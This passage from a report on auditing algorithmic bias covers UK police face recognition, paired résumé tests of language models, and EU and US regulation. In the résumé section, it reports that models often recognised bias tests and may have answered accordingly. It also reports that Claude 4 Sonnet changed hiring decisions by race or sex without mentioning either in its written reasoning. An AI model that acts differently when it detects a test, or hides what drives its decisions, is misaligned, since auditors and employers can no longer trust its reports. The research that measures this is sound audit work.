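If the algorithm were equally prone to false matches for every group, each group's share of false matches should roughly match its share of arrests. At the 0.70 threshold, Black women's share of false matches is about nine times their share of arrests, and Asian men's is almost four times theirs. The threshold increases the imbalance but reduces the total number of false matches, because only 13% of these searches return anyone.

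The laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, whereas police often have only a blurred CCTV still. Its database was also about a hundred times smaller than the real one, and deliberately balanced. A larger database contains more lookalikes, so false matches may be more common in practice. The increase could be greatest for white men, who probably make up most of the real database, which would narrow the gap. The test shows that the algorithm treats groups differently under controlled conditions, but its percentages don't transfer directly to police work.

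### What police had decided about the threshold

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads".

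In an earlier test, in 2022, the Home Office found that an updated algorithm produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men.

The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The documents describe this as a serious loss of effectiveness, but losing a lead matters only if it identified the right person. In the laboratory's results, even the strictest threshold missed only about 8% of true matches. If that held for police images, most of the lost leads must have been false. But true matches score lower when the probe image is poor, so the higher threshold may also have removed many useful leads. To settle the question, forces would have to record which faces returned at the lower threshold were the right person.

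The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But according to the Home Office summary, the police's operational setting finds over 99% of true matches, which in the laboratory's table corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, the FPIR for Black women was about 10% or more. The same summary describes the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with those rates if police were routinely searching at such a setting.

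The Home Office's main defence is that officers, not the algorithm, make the decisions. A trained operator checks the returned images, an investigating officer reviews any match, and both are supposed to look for other evidence. According to the documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. The leads on the subject at the APCC, the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

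### The ICO's response and its audits of police forces

The ICO, which regulates how both police and recruiters use personal data, learned of the bias only about a week before the Home Office published the test. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". Three months later, the ICO wrote in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that it was still in dialogue with the Home Office.

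The ICO was already auditing police forces, and in August 2025 it published its findings on South Wales Police and Gwent Police (ICO, 2025). It cautioned that these findings did not give other forces a "green light". The audit covered staff training, how long the forces kept personal information, and their data protection impact assessments, which assess the risks of using people's data. It also found that trained staff oversaw the software's results. The audit did not focus on the technology itself, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*.

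South Wales Police had particular reason to examine bias. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached its equality duty by not making sure its live face recognition software was free of racial or sex bias. The ICO told Computer Weekly that it had intervened on Bridges's side.

Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, unlike database searches made after a crime. Essex Police paused its live deployments before its audit because it had identified possible accuracy and bias problems. At Leicestershire Police, the auditors examined searches of stored images. They advised the force to cover its use of the Police National Database in its face recognition policy, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

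By August 2026 the ICO had audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted or partially accepted all of them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied less well when searching stored images than when using live facial recognition. The ICO wanted clearer senior responsibility, better training and records, and checks that images came from appropriate sources and were not kept too long. It also told forces to check their systems for accuracy and bias.

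These audits cover parts of the process that a laboratory cannot test with volunteers' photographs. The National Physical Laboratory explicitly did not test whether officers correct the algorithm's mistakes, which the Home Office relies on them to do. An auditor can check whether those officers have been trained and whether the force records their decisions. As with the recruitment tools, the ICO's method is much less suited to finding an error in the algorithm. The ICO audited the South Wales and Gwent forces without discovering that the national search tool produced more false matches for some groups. It learned of the problem from the people who had commissioned the laboratory test.

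The ICO now advises all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist. A single force would struggle to repeat the national test, which needed hundreds of volunteers and a specially balanced database. But it could record, for each group, how often officers reject a suggested match and how often later evidence shows that an accepted match was wrong.

### The inspection and the planned law

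The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the searches. Its findings, which CaraComp summarised in November 2026, bear on whether human review is a sufficient safeguard. Officers had sometimes relied on a possible match without enough further checks. Forces did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without a record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

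UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. The percentage doesn't separate correct matches from incorrect ones, and it can't show how the algorithm's bias affected the people in those images.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested it and found settings that combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation". That is encouraging, though "significant" has the same weakness here as it did for Cognitec's algorithm at 0.85. The summary also leaves national changes to the threshold to the police "as a matter of operational policy", so forces could again press for a lower one. The Home Office promised to monitor accuracy and fairness in use, and planned an operational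 trial for early 2026. The inspection figures end too soon to show whether the new algorithm has replaced the old one.

In November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for organisations that use the technology, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, had asked the Home Office to consider how regulators would learn promptly of known risks of bias.

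## Testing language models that screen résumés

Software that reads text is easier to test than face recognition, which requires photographs of many different people. The tester can change only the applicant's name and keep everything else the same. Some employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read and score applications, and researchers have run many of these paired tests on such models. Most of the gaps they have found are small, and the studies differ on which groups the models favour.

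### From employers to language models

Social scientists and government agencies have used paired tests to detect discrimination by people for at least fifty years, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024). In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names and about 9.7% of those with white-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compares this gap with the results of a later experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

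An employer who received one résumé twice under different names would notice, so these experiments compare averages over many similar applications. A language model can read both versions in separate requests without any record of the other. The test then has four steps:

1. Collect résumés and job descriptions, and remove names and other signs of group membership.
2. Make copies of each résumé that differ only in the sign being tested. Use many names for each group, so that one unusual name can't decide the result.
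3. Send each copy to the model with the same instructions and record its decision or score. Repeat the request if the answers vary.
4. Calculate the difference for each résumé, average the differences, and estimate the uncertainty. A hundred answers about one résumé reveal little about other résumés, so the calculation should not treat them as a hundred independent cases.

### A worked example

An auditor might give a model two versions of each of 1,000 résumés, one with a white-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name, and ask the model whether to interview the applicant.

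| | Black-named version: yes | Black-named version: no |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version: yes | 420 | 50 |
| White-named version: no | 30 | 500 |

The model recommends 47% of the white-named versions and 45% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2 percentage points. In 920 pairs the name made no difference. McNemar's test asks whether chance could have split the other 80 pairs as unevenly as 50 to 30:

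z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named version gets a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black-named version does. The result is 20 ÷ √80 = 2.24, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.25 to 3.75 points.

The two-sample z-test, which auditors use for real applicants, would give only 0.90 for the same two rates, because it has to allow for differences in qualifications between the two groups. Here the qualifications are identical. The impact ratio is 0.96, so a paired test can detect an effect of race that is much too small to fail the four-fifths rule.

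### Tests published in 2024

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 public résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the most similar tenth of the résumés for each job.

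The study tested each model in each occupation. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Résumés with white men's names did better than those with Black men's names in every test. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they don't show how large the gaps were. The study made more than three million comparisons, enough for quite small gaps to be statistically significant.

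The result also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names instead, the selection favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. At least part of the apparent racial preference was therefore a response to how often a name appears in text.

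Gaebler and colleagues tested eight chat models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four versions of Claude, on the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The models scored each applicant from 1 to 5.

The researchers first calculated impact ratios from GPT-3.5's scores for the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants when selection required a score of 5, white applicants did better when it required at least a 4, and the groups were nearly equal when it required at least a 3. These ratios were imprecise and could not separate bias from real differences in qualifications. The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and minority applicants moderately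 higher than white applicants. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, the researchers cautioned that developers may have overcorrected when training the models to avoid bias.

Auditors who report results for race and sex separately can also miss bias against a group defined by both, such as Black men. An, Huang and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés for *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). The model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones, according to a summary in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

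### Adding realistic job details

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate could remove the gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this with simple prompts (the instructions a user gives a model). They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

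When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these prompts still included an instruction not to discriminate. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

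Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but the gap was about the same size without it. Even with names removed, models still favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned a historically Black college, though that preference could also reflect the college's prestige or region.

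Auditors could not have found the bias by reading the models' written explanations. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They located the patterns of activity that distinguish Black from white and male from female applicants, then shifted that activity to the midpoint for every applicant. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models don't have. Their tests were also less realistic than actual hiring, since most prompts lacked a detailed job description.

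*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that prompt instructions were similarly weak outside the West. Five models favoured women when reading Japanese résumés, even when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

### Tests of newer models

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real American job postings and asked for yes-or-no decisions on phone interviews. The table shows some of their results.

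| Model | Release | Racial gap | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 points for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points for Black names | 1.85 points for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.84 points for women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 1.04 points for Black names | 0.63 points for women |
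| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |

No model released after 2023 significantly favoured white names or men. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, probably due to changes in how developers train them. But the older generation consists only of GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants for teaching jobs, so the release date can't be the whole explanation.

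Claude 3 Haiku selected only about a quarter of the profiles, so its 5.8-point gap implies an impact ratio for men of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For hiring, they combined 12 résumés with 40 names and asked the models for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no interview decision, and a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on average, and the gap in interview decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

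This is good evidence that any racial gap in hiring was small under those conditions. It does not refute Karvonen and Marks, because the prompts included no company description and no instruction to be highly selective.

### Why the results conflict

The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested measure how closely a résumé resembles a job description, while a chat model follows instructions to judge the applicant. Developers usually give chat models further training to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers. That may be why the embedding models tended to favour white names and many of the chat models did not, but none of these studies isolates the cause.

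A model can show a larger gap between groups when it compares candidates than when it scores them separately, because even a slight preference can decide a choice between two almost equally good CVs. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between pairs of artificial CVs for 70 occupations. Each pair appeared twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant gap.

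The order of the CVs mattered more than sex in Rozado's test, since the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. An employer whose software lists applicants alphabetically could therefore favor people whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

Vohra and Ravikiran let the models rank applications as tied. When four applications were identical except for racially distinctive names, the models tied them every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias. The ties may therefore mean that the models ignored race, recognised a test or detected identical text. For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings of applications that varied in quality, which the models seldom described as fairness tests. They found no significant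 racial gap in those rankings either.

The direction of bias can also depend on the kind of output tested. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews. Keita and colleagues gave the same model 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. When acting as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries that were on average $899 higher for the men. Across five older models and two recruiter roles, the estimates for men were between 0.98% and 2.82% higher.

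But their male and female résumés differed in wording as well as names. The male version might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager". In a further experiment on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. For GPT-4o-mini, only the wording had a significant effect. For the other three models in that experiment, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in the ordinary recruiter role, and male-coded wording raised it further.

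Keita and colleagues point out that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race. An auditor who compares names associated with poor Black families and rich white families could therefore mistake class bias for racial bias. Either bias would affect those applicants in the same way, but the two might need different remedies.

### What a paired test can establish

If everything else is identical and the auditor has allowed for random variation, a difference in results shows that the changed signal caused it. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's code or training data. This method supports a stronger claim about cause than outcome statistics can, but only for the models, prompts and résumés tested.

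An audit has to assign each group's names to equally strong applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, a new wording of the instructions seemed to lower the scores of applications with Black names by about 0.3 points, but their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications more often. The gap disappeared after they corrected this.

A finding of no effect also has limits. A model that deducts points for career breaks would pass the test, even if it rejected more women as a result. Gaebler and colleagues give the similar example of a system that deletes names before scoring, which would pass any test that changes only names, however it used other clues to race or sex. When they removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

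Paired tests also can't show what happens to an employer's real applicants, who differ in experience, education and writing style. Measuring that requires outcome data like the data pymetrics supplied. And testing a model through its public interface can't show the effect of an employer's own prompt, cut-off score or recruiters.

### Testing a particular deployment

An employer should therefore test the whole system it uses, with the settings it uses. A reasonable test would include the following:

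- *Real materials.* Use the actual job descriptions, company text, instructions and cut-off scores, with past applications from which identifying details have been removed. Report results for each type of job, because pooling can hide a gap.
- *Several signals.* Vary names, pronouns, colleges and memberships separately as well as together. Names can't reveal most disabilities, so those need their own test. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it.
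- *The real output.* If the tool ranks people, test rankings and change the order of the candidates. If it writes summaries for recruiters, examine those. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly a million summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but evaluative language varied at the extremes, which a comparison of averages could miss.
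- *A check on the test itself.* Add a known penalty for one group to the results and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect penalties of 0.25 and 0.50 ranking positions, but not 0.05 or 0.10. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) argues that published studies rarely confirm that their method can detect bias at all.

The auditor should decide in advance how small a gap the test needs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a gap g requires roughly 7.84 × d ÷ g² pairs, where d is the share of pairs that get different answers. With d at 8%, as in the worked example, detecting a 2-point gap requires about 1,600 pairs, and a 1-point gap about 6,300.

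The employer should then calculate selection rates for its real applicants. If the rates differ between groups but the paired test found no difference, the cause may be other clues to group membership, real differences in qualifications, or an unjustified requirement. The auditor has to examine what the system rewards and whether the job requires it.

### When the underlying model changes

An employer that rents a model from a provider may not control when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same paired test three times over 13 months, using models from five providers to make decisions about investing in start-ups. A model accessed under the same name a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias. The test covered investment rather than hiring, but employers often rent models in the same way. An annual audit like the one New York requires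 could be out of date within weeks.

Facchini recommends recording the model version for every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. An employer can also ask for a version that won't change, though providers eventually withdraw old versions. Keita and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their follow-up experiment because it had been retired.

Before switching to a new version of the model, the employer should run the old and new versions on the same résumés, with the same names and prompts, so that differences between applicants don't affect the comparison. The measured change can still be more uncertain than it looks. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated comparisons of error rates before and after updates. In one setting, intervals that should have contained the true change 95% of the time did so 92% of the time with one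 standard method and 85% with another. The employer should therefore interpret small changes cautiously. It should also rerun the test after changing its own prompt or cut-off.

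## European and American law: who must test and who may inspect

Outside New York City, employers can mostly decide whether to run tests like these. The European Union's AI Act (2024) will make some bias testing compulsory, mainly for the companies that develop hiring tools. These companies will assess their own compliance before selling a tool, and public authorities will be able to inspect the documents and data behind it. American federal agencies have withdrawn from much of this work, so outsiders may have to sue to get a developer's records.

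### When the European duties begin

The Act treats AI used in hiring, credit assessment and policing as high-risk. Developers of such systems originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply, and some press reports still give that date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, as published in the Official Journal, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the original deadline. Lawmakers said they postponed it because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties.

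Tools already on the market by the deadline are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer could launch a résumé screener in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to new customers for years without meeting the duties. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the developer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. How many tools stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining a model on new data as a significant change.

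### What the developer of a hiring tool must do

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current duties.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom employers will use the tool, and reflect the place and setting where it will be used. A developer that trained its model on American applicants may therefore need other data before selling it in Poland. Splitting a database at random, as one company in the ICO's audits did, would not be enough to meet these requirements.

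The developer must also address its assumptions about what the data measure, for example that recruiters' past decisions show who would do the job well. It must then examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of bias, a pass mark or a list of groups to compare. European standards bodies are expected to supply some of the detail, and regulators will presume that developers that follow the official standards comply. The article also deals mainly with datasets, and a model can treat groups unequally even when its data look balanced, as Amsterdam's reweighted fraud model did in live use.

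Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the tool's life. The developer must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions it gives employers. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe how well the tool performs for particular groups. An employer could then learn that a screener misses more good candidates in one group than in another, though the words "when appropriate" give developers some room to leave this out. If a tool keeps learning after launch, for instance from managers' corrections, the developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

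The developer must write the technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation includes signed and dated test reports and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Small companies may use a simplified form. The tool must log events automatically, and its design must let staff understand its limits and override its output. Staff should also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation.

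The next step is a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets all these requirements. For some systems, a notified body does this, which is an outside organisation that a public authority has approved for the task. According to *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, only biometric systems among the stand-alone categories may need a notified body. The developer of a hiring tool does the assessment itself, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

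| System | Who assesses it before sale | Who can inspect it later |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool from a specialist vendor | The developer | A national market surveillance authority |
| Hiring tool from the company that also developed its general-purpose model | The developer | The EU's AI Office |
| Credit-scoring model that a bank developed | The bank | Usually the national financial supervisor |
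| Face recognition for police searches | A public authority, unless the developer fully applies official standards and chooses to assess itself | The data protection authority or a body with similar independence |

After the sale, the developer must follow a plan for monitoring the tool and correct the problems it finds. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the system continues to learn and the developer planned and documented the change in advance.

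### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A developer needs data on ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, but EU and British law restrict the use of such data as special category data. Sex and age are not in that category. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as employers, and to developers and users of other AI. Lawmakers reasoned that an organisation using a system can also cause bias. An employer might do so through its choice of cut-off score.

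The permission applies only if using the data is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate. The organisation must control access to the data, use protections such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data. It may not let other parties see the data, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity test, and the final text keeps it.

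The ban on sharing could hinder outside audits. On a plain reading, a developer could not rely on Article 4a to give university researchers its applicants' ethnicity. The researchers might have to send the developer their code and receive totals in return, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. Deletion is also a problem, because an inspector who arrives afterwards can't repeat the developer's calculations on the same people.

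Article 4a already applies, so developers can use it to prepare for the 2027 deadline. An employer that adds its own prompt or cut-off to a rented model may now collect the data needed to test the result, but the article expressly creates no duty for employers to look for bias.

### What inspectors may demand

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products after they reach the market. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires developers of high-risk systems to give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where they need it for their work. The authorities can access this material remotely. They can obtain source code only through a reasoned request, and only if two conditions are both met: they need the code to judge whether the system complies, and checks based on the documents and data have been exhausted or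 proved insufficient.

This restriction may matter less for bias than it seems, since the adverse impact at pymetrics was found from its scores rather than its code. Article 74 guarantees access to the data used to develop a tool, but an inspector who wants selection rates for real applicants will also need employers' records. An authority could probably demand those too, because the Act extends the EU's general market surveillance powers to organisations that use AI systems.

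Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, have less direct access to information. Under Article 77 as amended, they can ask the market surveillance authority for information they need for their work. The authority must provide it without undue delay, obtaining it from the developer or employer if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. Equality bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly. This arrangement could spare them from employing their own engineers, but it makes them depend on another authority's speed and skill.

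The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose developer also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its staff can enter business premises, copy records and require an explanation of how a system works. It can appoint outside auditors, order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection. It must publish its non-compliance decisions and name the companies involved, which the ICO did not do for recruitment tools.

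### The choice between self-assessment and outside assessment

The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new Act. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources.

The capacity of notified bodies is a serious concern. Late standards and unfinished national arrangements had already made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. If every hiring tool had to wait for a notified body, the queue could delay corrections to biased tools as well as new launches, since a correction may count as a substantial modification. A small developer might also struggle to afford an outside inspection, given that Pymetrics paid about $104,000 for one inspection of its software. A developer can rerun its own tests whenever the model changes, and its staff already know the system.

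However, a developer that assesses itself chooses how to measure bias and which data to use, and decides whether the result is good enough. Some companies the ICO audited had done nothing about unbalanced training data. The public learned of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in Upstart's model only because an outside monitor reported it.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, so it could find weak testing before anyone uses the tool.

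Many of New York City's published audits contain miscalculated ratios, so hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee a sound result. Self-assessment could work reasonably well if developers expect inspectors to examine their files and rerun their tests. If European authorities mostly wait for complaints, as New York City's did, hardly anyone outside the companies will check the self-assessments.

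### The federal retreat in the United States

American federal law has no equivalent of these duties. It relies on discrimination law, and the government has stopped enforcing much of disparate-impact law, the part that matters most for automated tools. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact in hiring software.

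Employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation over disparate impact. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue.

The order also told the agencies that enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to review their pending disparate-impact cases against lenders. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under that Act. The proposal weakened lenders' legal incentive to search for less discriminatory alternatives, as Upstart's monitor had searched for them, though deliberate discrimination in lending remains illegal.

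### California and Colorado

Testing is voluntary in California, but it can affect the outcome of a lawsuit. Under regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when an applicant accuses an employer of discrimination through an automated system. The quality, scope, date and results of the tests matter, as does the employer's response to them. An employer that found a large gap between groups and did nothing could be worse off than one that found the same gap and replaced the tool. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which preserves evidence for applicants who sue.

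Colorado nearly imposed much broader duties. Its 2024 AI law would have required risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to the law firm Proskauer. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The original law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

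Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and apply when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A Colorado applicant may then learn that software influenced a rejection, but the employer won't have had to assess whether that software disadvantages particular groups.

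### Mobley v. Workday

Litigation can force a company to disclose records that no regulator has asked for. In the most closely watched case, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software, which many employers use to process job applications, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

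In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) preliminarily approved the age claim as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. She did not decide that question, and Workday can ask her to reconsider the approval after the two sides exchange evidence.

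Workday then argued, HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading. The California court had rejected it in 2017, but Workday argued that a more recent Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, undermined that ruling. Lin let the age claim proceed. On 6 July 2026 she also refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, because doing so would not advance the case.

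Judge Lin had ruled on 22 June that Workday must also face claims under California law. The company had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing reported in Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, Lin called this "odd" for a company based in California. She said the argument would instead expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. The plaintiffs could still pursue the California claims if a higher court accepts Workday's reading of the federal age law.

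The plaintiffs have had less success obtaining Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on 29 May 2026 to order the company to hand over its bias-testing data. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results in their work. Privilege normally protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs' experts could still calculate selection rates if they obtained suitable application records.

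The ruling gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, who may be able to keep unfavourable results out of court. In California, however, a company may want to cite its testing in its defence. American courts generally don't let a party rely on some privileged material while withholding the rest, so a company that cites its good results would probably have to disclose the bad ones too.

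## Access, independence and accreditation of auditors

The Workday plaintiffs may have to rely on application records instead of the company's own bias tests. Different materials are useful for different questions about bias, so an auditor with less access to a company's system can sometimes learn more about how the system treats people.

### What each kind of access can show

| What the auditor sees | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
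|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing a name changes the result, and error rates on prepared test cases | How the system has treated real applicants |
| Outcome records | Selection rates by group, and error rates if the true outcomes are known | What caused a gap |
| Training data | Which groups have few records, and whether the labels look skewed | How the finished model treats people |
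| Code | Which inputs the system uses, and whether the company's bias test works as described | Results for real applicants |
| Model internals | Whether the model registers race or sex, and whether suppressing this changes its decisions | How often this affects real applicants |

These kinds of access let auditors check different things. The auditors who read pymetrics' source code could confirm that its bias test worked, but only the outcome records revealed adverse impact in particular jobs. To find out whether a fairer model is possible, an auditor needs data and a way to retrain the model, as Upstart's monitor had.

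### More queries or a closer look

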